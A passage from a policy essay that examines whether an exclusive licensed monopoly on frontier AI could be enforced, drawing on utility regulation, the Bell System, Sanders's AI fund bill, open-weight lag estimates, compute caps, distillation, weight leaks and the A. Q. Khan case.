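Two of Hassabis' competitors, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, praised his idea, as Peers reported in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei broadly agreed with Hassabis on the need for bodies that certify developers and can limit access to dangerous models. The Trump administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump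 Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

### How open rules could close the market

Even when a law allows new developers to enter the market, their cost of complying with it can keep them out. Neither Ball nor Hassabis estimates that cost. Much of it would probably be fixed, since testing a model for dangerous capabilities costs about the same whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million.

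Ball warns that a threshold set at today's frontier will later cover smaller firms, because he expects the cost of a given capability to fall about tenfold within a year. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train this year. At that rate, an equally capable one would cost $100 million next year and $10 million the year after. If compliance cost $50 million each time, it would add 5% to the first developer's training costs, 50% to the second's and 500% to the third's.

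Hassabis would avoid much of this problem by updating the benchmarks regularly and exempting models that had fallen behind. His rules would still be hardest on a company that matched the leaders cheaply, because its model would count as a frontier model but the company would not have the leaders' budget. It might also have no earlier product to bring in money while it waited for its review.

Some standards could exclude certain developers no matter how much they spent. Ball notes that open-weight developers often cannot monitor how people use their models, so a standard that required monitoring would shut many of them out. Hassabis would have developers help fix critical vulnerabilities that emerge after release, but an open-weight developer cannot repair copies already downloaded. Established companies that keep their weights private would find both requirements easier to accept. These companies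 would also have a say in the standards, because Hassabis would have the Frontier Labs consulted on the first tests.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding to the arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, when debt issuers paid credit-rating agencies for their own ratings. FINRA, which oversees US brokerages, requires public members of its board to outnumber industry representatives, but Nguyen and colleagues report concerns that a board's priorities can still drift. They want money from outside the industry to fund the writing of standards. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, which could also lower costs for newcomers.

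Established companies are already writing standards for themselves. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a White House statement that the six signatories of the September accord will have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These standards do not bind anyone else, but if Congress later made them a condition of releasing a model, the six companies would have written the entry requirements for their future competitors. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

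Existing American laws provide little evidence of whether common rules would keep developers out. As Tam explains in *United States*, California makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, which should cost little compared with a frontier training run. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. For now, the cost of chips and talent probably keeps out more developers than regulation does.

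If rules did close the market, a few companies would share it without any legislature having chosen them. They could still race one another, so they would lack the freedom to pause that supporters of a monopoly want. They would also face less of the competition that Hadshar and Davidson value.

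## The case for utility regulation or public ownership

Some writers expect a few companies to dominate AI whatever the rules on entry. They would either put those companies under public ownership or regulate them like railways and electricity suppliers, with public control over whom they serve and what they charge.

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) makes the fullest legal argument for regulation. It divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A company selling an AI application may have hundreds of competitors, but all of them rely on a few chip suppliers and three big cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Open-weight models do not remove this dependence, because they still have to run on those companies' machines. Narechania and Sitaraman want rules in place before the companies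 have enough money and influence to block them, whereas antitrust lawsuits usually begin after the harm has occurred.

### Utility rules for AI

Structural separation bars a company from certain lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped American railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that they could not favour their own coal over a competitor's. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from the layers above it, so a company that rented out computing power could not also sell models. They like the rule partly because it is easy to enforce. A regulator only has to check which businesses a company owns.

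Separation can also remove a competitor. Google trains its models on AI chips it designs itself, which are among the few rivals to Nvidia's. Narechania and Sitaraman would let a company keep chips and cloud together if that worked better, but Google would still have to give up its models, and its chip business would lose its most important internal customer.

A non-discrimination rule lets a company stay in both businesses but requires it to treat every customer alike, at published prices. A cloud company would have to offer a rival model developer the same terms as its own researchers. The rule is harder to police, because the company could quietly give its own staff better support or earlier access to new chips. It may also need price regulation, because a company could charge everyone the same ruinous price while its own subsidiary's payments went to the parent.

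Narechania and Sitaraman would also make it easier to change suppliers. Switching telephone companies became easier when regulators required them to let customers keep their numbers. A common API could do the same for software that now works with only one company's model.

Their public option is a government service that competes with private ones. They suggest a publicly run cloud for researchers and small companies, and point to a supercomputer that Japan was building for AI companies. They want the government to own the machines. If it bought time from the large cloud companies instead, the programme would strengthen the firms it was meant to compete with.

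Staffing would be difficult. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, ridicules the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's hope that a similar scheme could hire "more affordable mission-driven staff" when companies pay so much. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) cite rumours that Meta offered engineers $100 million each. They expect public money mostly to displace private investment, though they would support a state laboratory with a goal that companies were unlikely to pursue.

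A licensor could write most of these rules into an exclusive licence. The exception is the public option, because a government laboratory training frontier models would be a second supplier, and the licence would no longer be exclusive.

### How a regulator sets a monopoly's prices

A utility regulator first decides how much revenue the company may collect in a year, then divides that by expected sales to get a price. The usual formula for allowed revenue is

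R = O + sK

where O is operating costs, including depreciation (the value that equipment loses over the year), K is the capital base (the value of the equipment in use) and s is the permitted rate of return.

Suppose an AI licensee owns chips that cost $20 billion and writes them off over five years, or $4 billion a year. Electricity and staff cost another $2 billion a year. With a permitted return of 10% on the $20 billion, the licensee may collect $6 billion to cover its annual costs plus a $2 billion return, or $8 billion in total. If customers use 4,000 trillion tokens a year, the price is $2 per million tokens.

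The return a regulator allows is supposed to cover what lenders and shareholders require for their money. If the regulator sets it higher, the company profits from every extra dollar in its capital base. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that such a company will use too much capital.

Suppose the licensee can raise money at 8% and needs to serve more customers. It could pay engineers $100 million a year to make its software more efficient or buy another $1 billion of chips. In the first year the chips would cost customers $300 million ($200 million in depreciation and $100 million in permitted return), three times as much as the engineers. But shareholders would gain nothing from the engineers and $20 million from the chips, the difference between the 10% permitted return and the 8% cost of raising the money.

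In Averch and Johnson's model, a company that minimised its costs would choose capital and labour so that

MPK / MPL = r / w

where MPK and MPL are the extra output from one more unit of capital or labour, r is the cost of capital and w is the wage. A company with a limit on its return aims instead for

MPK / MPL = (r − a) / w, with a = λ(s − r) / (1 − λ)

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how tightly the limit binds. Whenever s is above r, a is positive, and the company acts as if capital were cheaper than it is. Averch and Johnson, who had the telephone industry in mind, added that such a company might enter other markets at a loss, because the equipment it bought there would enlarge its capital base.

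Regulators can refuse to count wasteful equipment. For an AI licensee, they would have to judge whether a new cluster of chips was necessary, and AI researchers disagree about that. If the licensor created the monopoly to slow AI development, the incentive would also work against that goal, because the licensee would earn more by building more computing power.

Chips make the capital base itself hard to set. A power station may run for forty years, and a mistake of three years in its expected life changes little. Large cloud companies have written off servers over about five or six years, but nobody knows how long a frontier AI chip will be worth running. The assumed life changes the price in the example considerably:

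| Assumed life of chips | First-year depreciation | Allowed revenue | Price per million tokens | Value left after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $6.7bn | $10.7bn | $2.67 | $0 |
| 5 years | $4.0bn | $8.0bn | $2.00 | $8bn |
| 6 years | $3.3bn | $7.3bn | $1.83 | $10bn |

If the regulator assumes the chips will last five years, but better ones make them worthless after three, $8 billion of their cost remains on the books. Either customers keep paying for useless chips or shareholders take the loss. Shareholders who expected to bear such losses would want a higher return from the start.

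Models raise the same problem if, as Ball expects, the cost of matching one falls quickly. The regulator would have to decide whether to count a model's original cost or its current cost in the capital base, and whether customers should also pay for training runs that failed.

A price cap avoids some of this. The regulator sets a maximum price, usually falling by a set percentage each year, and the company keeps whatever it saves by cutting costs. Britain imposed a cap on British Telecom in 1984, and American regulators used one for AT&T from 1989. But the regulator has to guess how fast costs will fall. Goldstein and Salib note that GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens at its release in August 2025, an eighth of the earlier price of OpenAI's less capable o3. Even a cap that fell by 20% a year would have been far too high.

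### The Bell System

The best American test of this kind of regulation is the Bell System, the group of companies under American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T). It came to operate about four-fifths of the country's telephones and carry nearly all its long-distance calls. Its subsidiary Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Labs did the research.

AT&T built its nationwide monopoly without a single exclusive licence. After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in the 1890s, thousands of independent telephone companies appeared. AT&T bought many of them and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. In December 1913, when AT&T faced an antitrust case, its vice-president Nathan Kingsbury wrote to the attorney general, promising that the company would sell its shares in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies without approval and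 let independents use its long-distance network. These promises became known as the Kingsbury Commitment. The independents survived, but mostly as local monopolies next to AT&T's, and AT&T kept the only national network. In 1921 Congress made it easier for AT&T to buy competitors again.

State commissions set local rates. The Communications Act of 1934 put interstate service under a new Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had to ensure that charges were "just and reasonable". A company also needed the FCC's permission to build a new interstate line, so AT&T's competitors needed approval from the agency that regulated AT&T.

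Under the monopoly, the share of American homes with a telephone rose from just over a third in 1940 to more than nine in ten by 1980. Long-distance charges helped keep local service cheap. Bell Labs, which had a steady income from telephone customers, invented the transistor in 1947.

AT&T also kept other companies' inventions off its network. Its rules banned customers from attaching anything it had not supplied, including the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear. The maker complained in 1948. The FCC sided with AT&T in 1955, but a federal appeals court overruled it the next year. In 1968 the FCC struck down AT&T's ban in a case about the Carterfone, which connected two-way radios to the telephone network. Even then, AT&T made customers rent a protective device for several years. The FCC ended this by introducing technical standards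 that any manufacturer could meet, and cheap answering machines, fax machines and modems followed.

Long-distance competition arrived just as slowly. Microwave Communications, Inc. (MCI) applied in 1963 to build a radio link between Chicago and St Louis for business customers, and the FCC approved it in 1969 by a one-vote margin. When MCI began selling ordinary long-distance calls in the 1970s, the FCC tried to stop it, and an appeals court again overruled the regulator.

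The Defense Department defended AT&T's monopoly for decades. The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T, arguing in part that Western Electric's prices inflated the capital base on which customers paid a return. Defence officials replied that a break-up would disrupt AT&T's military work, including running the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory. The case ended in 1956 with AT&T intact, though it had to license its patents and stay out of most unregulated businesses. The Justice Department sued again in 1974, and in 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged it to drop the case because the armed forces relied on a single, centrally managed network.

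This time the argument failed, and in January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional companies in 1984. The settlement required them to maintain a single point of contact for military and emergency needs, so the government kept central coordination without a single owner. The Defense Department had also overestimated how well the monopoly served it. In the 1960s AT&T had dismissed a design by Paul Baran of RAND for a network that could survive a nuclear attack by sending messages in small packets, the method the internet later used.

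The Bell System stayed solvent throughout and largely exclusive for half a century. An AI licensee could not count on similar exclusivity. A rival telephone company had to lay wires to American homes or use AT&T's, whereas a foreign AI developer can reach American customers over the internet.

### Public stakes and nationalisation

Regulation leaves the profits and most decisions with private owners. In June 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give the public half of each large AI company. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that the companies built their models from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He draws a comparison with oil, which pays for public funds in Norway and Alaska.

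The bill would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI hardware, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Each would pay a one-time tax in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more to the fund, and its existing owners' stake would fall from 100% to 50%. If it later sold 10 shares to investors, it would have to give the fund another 10, so the public would keep its half and private owners would bear all the dilution.

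A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose directors. The president would nominate its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party. The directors could put worker welfare, public safety and other public goals ahead of profit. Because the fund would receive half of every class of share, founders could not use shares with extra votes to overrule it, as they could in Bostrom's example. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a proposal but could not pass one if the private owners all opposed it.

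Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, promises an annual payout of 5%. That is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 a person. But the bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares. For the fund to receive $350 billion from dividends alone, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total, and Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are not profitable. Sanders answered that the public could not lose money on shares it had not bought. That addresses the risk of a loss but does not explain where the cash would come from.

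The bill would not create a monopoly. It bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate competing companies. This protects competition, but Sanders also wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and the commission might break the law if it voted for every company to delay its next model. The bill would also force companies to split their AI business from everything else within 90 days, but one company could still own chips, data centres and models, which Narechania and Sitaraman want to separate. Fortune considers the bill unlikely to become law, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

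Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for a public stake of more than half. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the government should take the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He regards this as a question of sovereignty, because a few rich men control something he compares to a weapon of mass destruction and are embedding it in the security services. He was answering readers who thought he wanted a bailout, some of whom were thinking of the large sums France paid when it nationalised companies in the 1980s.

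Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act, but the law does not support this. The Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. The original 1950 Act let the president requisition property for defence if the government paid for it, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. Congress could pass a new law, but the government would still have to pay for what it took.

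A takeover also may not change who runs the industry. In August 1918 the US government put the telephone system under Post Office control. It paid AT&T for the use of its property, left AT&T's managers in charge and raised rates. A year later it handed the system back, and AT&T kept most of the higher rates.

### Objections to public control

Adam Thierer rejects both full nationalisation and public stakes in AI companies in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He wrote after Sanders's article and after reports that Trump administration officials had discussed taking such stakes. He argues that people find out which ideas work through competition, and that a government that owned AI companies would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

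The Hush-A-Phone case supports Thierer, since the regulator spent years defending AT&T's ban on a plastic cup that attached to the telephone mouthpiece. But the Carterfone decision let new companies enter the market by requiring open access, which supports Narechania and Sitaraman. Thierer's objection is stronger against a single nationalised developer than against Sanders's bill, which would leave several companies competing.

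Goldstein and Salib deny that AI is a natural monopoly, but they argue that even if it became one, the government should do nothing, at least for now. They think price and quality regulation would be a disaster for AI because nobody can predict which research will succeed, so many companies have to make expensive bets, most of which will fail. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work suggests that companies innovate most when they face some competition but can still profit from being first.

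AT&T invented the transistor while it was a monopoly with regulated prices, so such regulation does not stop invention. The company was much slower to let customers use what others had invented. Goldstein and Salib's criticism also applies more to price regulation than to structural separation or open access, which Narechania and Sitaraman propose mainly to make room for competitors.

Goldstein and Salib can recommend doing nothing because they expect fast followers to keep prices down. These companies match the leader's models some months later at much lower cost. An exclusive licence would ban them from the licensor's market. Unless foreign models took their place, the licensor would have to regulate the licensee's prices or let it charge what it liked.

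## Whether unlicensed developers would catch up

If one company could supply all the AI that customers wanted more cheaply than several could, few rivals would enter, and an exclusive licence would mostly confirm a monopoly that the market was already producing. But if latecomers can match the leader at low cost, the licensor has to keep them out by law for as long as the monopoly lasts.

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. Let C(Q) be the lowest cost at which a single firm can produce a quantity Q. The market is a natural monopoly if

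C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

however two firms divide the output between them.

### The argument that AI is a natural monopoly

A frontier model costs a lot to train but little to run for each extra query. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning therefore has the costs of a natural monopoly. Each extra query spreads the training cost more thinly, so the largest supplier has the lowest average cost. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra also expect the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly.

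In the simplest version, a developer pays a fixed sum F to train its model and c for each unit of output, so Q units cost C(Q) = F + cQ. Two developers that share the market pay 2F + cQ between them, because the second training run adds F without increasing output. Goldstein and Salib give rough figures of $1 billion to train GPT-5 and $5 billion to serve ChatGPT's users. With those figures, one developer would spend $6 billion, and two would spend $7 billion to serve the same people.

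Narechania also argues that a popular product collects more conversations, its developer trains a better model on them, and the better model attracts more users. If this continued, a small early lead could become too large for anyone to close.

### The argument from fast following

Goldstein and Salib answer that fixed costs keep rivals out only if they are large compared with the market. OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. On the figures above, four developers sharing ChatGPT's users would together spend only $9 billion. That total leaves out research, which Goldstein and Salib think explains much of the industry's losses. If F includes failed experiments as well as the final training run, a second developer would duplicate far more than $1 billion of spending.

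They also point out that a factory with high fixed costs is not a natural monopoly once it is full, because a second firm may be able to build the next factory more cheaply. This applies less well to AI, because a developer that runs out of capacity can copy its weights to another data centre without retraining the model, whereas a new competitor has to pay for training.

Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that the cost of catching up falls quickly. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train and was the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training V3, a much better model than GPT-4, for just over $5 million. V3 was only slightly behind OpenAI's best model at the time. Critics replied that the $5 million figure excluded the research behind V3, but Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI's published figure also excludes research, and that others can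 now use what DeepSeek learned.

One estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. Matching the capability of a $1 billion training run would then cost about $125 million two years later. If the cost of laying track had fallen that fast, a second railway could have opened a few years after the first and charged less.

Followers also benefit because large increases in compute reduce a model's prediction error only slightly. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would have an error about 12% higher. To halve its error, the leader would need about a million times as much compute. But a small difference in prediction error can determine whether a model completes a long task, so a follower with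 a 12% higher error may be much less capable in practice.

Goldstein and Salib think user data matters much less than it did when Narechania wrote. Developers now make much of their progress through reinforcement learning. They give a model hard problems whose answers a computer can check, let it make many attempts, and adjust its weights to favour the reasoning that worked. This requires good problems and simulated environments more than it requires many users. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that user data could matter again for work such as an electrician's, where a model might learn by directing people on site.

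Those environments are expensive too. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including reinforcement learning environments. The change may have replaced one barrier, the need for many users, with another, a large fixed cost.

The market's history supports Goldstein and Salib's argument. In 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the newly invented transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Customers also value different things in different models, and some pay for more than one.

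Goldstein and Salib's case is strong for models a few months behind the frontier but weaker for the frontier itself, where costs keep rising and only a handful of companies compete. An exclusive licence would have to cover both kinds of model, because customers will often accept a slightly older model if it costs much less.

If Goldstein and Salib are right that rivals tend to catch up, the licensor would have to keep enforcing exclusivity. A water company needs little protection from competitors, since a second set of pipes would usually lose money, but an AI licensee would need constant protection. Rivals could profit by matching its previous model, and would profit more if the licensee charged monopoly prices. A licence would help by making open investment in a rival illegal within its territory. Goldstein and Salib's evidence, by contrast, comes from a market where followers could raise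 money, hire staff and sell their models freely.

### How far behind the followers are

The best measure of how quickly developers can follow the leaders comes from open-weight models, which anyone can test. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four months on average. For each day, it took the leading open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the overall leader had not been significantly better. This test was lenient, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

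In mid-2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put these models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four months earlier.

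In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thought would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind, and the simulated network had no active defenders. It also warns that open-weight models may not match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

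Newer figures suggest a somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier on cybersecurity. In September, open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. These tests differ from AISI's and from Epoch's general index, so they do not show that the gap is growing.

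All these figures may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot practise on, and found that the gap was almost twice as large on the private ones. Epoch also notes that the leading companies do not always release their best models. If the true lag were twice Epoch's estimate, it would be about eight months.

An American licence would not bind Z.ai or DeepSeek, so Americans could download a model about half a year behind the licensee's unless the licensor could stop them.

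### How long a compute cap would work

Suppose a licensor caps all training outside the licence at a tenth of the compute used for today's best model. As algorithms and data improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, today's best capability comes under the cap after

months = 12 × log 10 / log g

The answer depends on g, which researchers disagree widely about. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues that covered only pre-training and found roughly a 3-fold gain each year between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 4-fold a year, one of them a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

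MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI) estimated much higher rates using models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, its analyst drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median line implied that the compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold each year. A weighted average, using weights the analyst chose by judgement, implied about 60-fold.

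Epoch AI's best guess is about 10-fold. The 6-fold rate in the table is between the older estimates and Epoch's guess.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Months under a cap at one tenth | Months under a cap at one hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, pre-training only | 25 | 50 |
| 6-fold | Middle value | 15 | 31 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 12 | 24 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 10 | 20 |
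| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 7 | 13 |

None of these rates is precise. Epoch gives an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2-fold and 50-fold, so the cap at one tenth could hold for 7 to 40 months. MIRI's analyst expects about a 20-fold gain over the next year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold. Companies often do not disclose how much compute they used, and some train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

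The rates may also be lower for developers who have to obey a cap, because some improvements only help much in large training runs. In an experiment described in the Epoch essay, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design to reach the same performance at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* makes the same point about several other inventions.

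That experiment led to an estimated overall gain of only 2.23-fold a year at 10^23 FLOP, which would keep today's best capability above the cap for about 34 months. But the estimate is extrapolated from runs about 100,000 times smaller and does not account for better data. Developers under the cap could also use many of the methods that need scale, because a tenth of today's largest training run is still very large.

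A licensor could keep lowering the cap, as Hausenloy and colleagues propose for MAGIC, but it would soon have to look for very small projects. Suppose the cap starts at 10^25 FLOP, which takes about 3,200 of the chips in the earlier example 90 days. With a 3-fold yearly gain, the licensor would have to lower the cap after three years to what about 120 chips could do in 90 days. With a 10-fold gain, the cap would have to fall to what about three chips could do. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a compute threshold may become unworkable as advanced models get smaller and cheaper to build.

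### Keeping a lead and keeping a capability exclusive

The licensee would improve too. If it had ten times as much compute as anyone else and everyone's efficiency rose tenfold a year, outsiders would reach its present level in a year, but by then its own efficiency would also have risen tenfold. It would stay a year ahead for as long as it kept ten times the compute.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot fully keep up. They can invent more efficient methods, but so can the leaders, who have more compute for experiments and pay better. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Companies with less compute can also copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders copy theirs too, and copying still requires experiments to find out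 what works and then a new training run, which might take three months.

A lead may be enough to protect the licensee's most valuable business. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, argues that the best closed models keep opening up new and more valuable tasks, which leaves open-weight models in "perpetual catch-up". The licensee could charge a high price for those tasks until an unlicensed developer's model could do them too.

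A licensed monopoly would find it harder to keep its market for older tasks. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 and another open-weight model, Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Both models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it tested and $46 with GLM-5.2.

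The licensee's lead is often not enough for safety. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the danger depends on when outsiders reach that capability, and it remains even if the licensee has since built something better. At a 10-fold yearly gain, a cap at one tenth would keep each new dangerous capability exclusive to the licensee for about a year. Once someone publishes the weights of a model with that capability, users can remove its safeguards.

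That year could still be useful. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and the licensee could give them its best model to find and repair weaknesses in software. Defenders would have to move fast, because in October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Defences against a new pathogen could take much longer than a year, so the delay would help less there.

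The licensee would lose part of its lead if it paused in the way that supporters of a monopoly want. Unlicensed developers might also slow down, since they learn partly from the licensee's new models, but the licensor could not count on that.

### Distillation

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on answers from its Claude models. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, whereas researchers have distilled DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into other models using about 4 billion.

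How well distillation works depends on the size of the new model. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. The smallest model came much closer to R1 on a mathematics test, scoring 83.9% against R1's 97.3%, so distillation may transfer a narrow skill more easily than broad ability.

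Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in compute severalfold but doesn't close it. If distillation cut the compute a follower needed to a third, a cap at one tenth of the leader's compute would delay the follower about as much as a cap at three tenths would without distillation. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the delay would fall from 12 months to about six. This may overstate the effect of distillation, because some estimates of efficiency gains already include it.

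The licensee could refuse to sell its best model, or sell it only to customers it trusted. Epoch expects this to make distillation harder, but it would also reduce the licensee's income and the public's benefit from the monopoly. MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI could not easily withhold its models, because it would promise cheap access to countries outside the project in return for their restraint. Restrictions on how those countries used the models would have to prevent distillation as well as misuse.

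### Stolen and leaked weights

Someone with a copy of the weights does not have to catch up. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove the copies but could not recover them all, and developers quickly built new models from the leaked weights. That July Meta released the next version openly.

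In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that Mistral, a French company, had shared for early access. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and made no serious attempt to recall the model. In both cases the weights leaked through people outside the company who had permission to use them. A licensee that shared weights with member governments or product companies would run the same risk.

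Thieves have also taken information about how companies build models. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and stolen details of the company's AI designs from staff discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems that held its models. OpenAI did not tell the public about the breach at the time.

None of these cases involved the weights of the best closed model at the time. They are weak evidence about how often such thefts happen, because successful thieves have good reason to keep quiet. A stolen model would keep any dangerous capabilities, but it would lose its commercial value as the licensee's models improved, unless the thief could use it to speed up further research.

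### Departing staff

Employees take knowledge with them when they leave, usually without breaking the law. In 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors. An exclusive licence would stop former employees from founding a similar company in the licensor's territory, but they could join a developer abroad.

Some employees take documents too. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. While working with technology companies in China, he had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that ran its data centres. The conviction came almost three years after he finished copying them.

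MAGIC's staff would sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison, and would be banned from taking similar jobs afterwards. California, where many American AI researchers work, generally refuses to enforce such job bans, so Congress would probably have to override state law to allow one there. Neither measure can stop outsiders from working out a method themselves. Epoch gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months despite limited public information.

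### A. Q. Khan and Urenco

Urenco is a historical example of several governments jointly controlling a sensitive technology. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up the company in the early 1970s to enrich uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed. Enriched uranium can fuel power stations or, at higher concentrations, nuclear weapons.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined one of Urenco's Dutch subcontractors in 1972. His work gave him access to secret centrifuge documents, some of which his employer asked him to translate. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan, taking centrifuge designs and information about suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium with centrifuges in 1978, could produce weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

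The Dutch authorities had suspected Khan before he left but did not arrest him. Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister in 1975, claimed thirty years later that the CIA had asked them to let him go so that it could watch him. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict two years later because prosecutors had not properly served him with a summons.

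Urenco is still one of the world's largest suppliers of enriched uranium, even though its owners lost control of a technology that could help make weapons. An AI licensee could similarly keep a commercial lead over rivals who had already obtained its most dangerous capabilities.

The comparison has limits. Khan took designs, and Pakistan still needed years of engineering, specialised parts and a factory to use them. A thief with a model's weights would have the finished product and need only suitable chips to run it. But centrifuge designs remained useful for decades, while AI models become outdated within months for most commercial purposes. Urenco also never had a monopoly on enrichment, since the United States, the Soviet Union and others had their own plants. Khan is famous because he succeeded, so a licensor can't learn from his case how many similar attempts failed.

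## Whether a monopoly over chips and data centres could be enforced

A licensor might find it easier to enforce a monopoly over compute than over the knowledge of how to build a model. Khan copied centrifuge designs and left the originals behind, so nothing was missing from Urenco's files. A chip can only be in one place at a time, anyone who wants another has to buy one, and very few companies can make them. Belfield adds that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. They also go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot rely on a stockpile for long.

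### The supply chain

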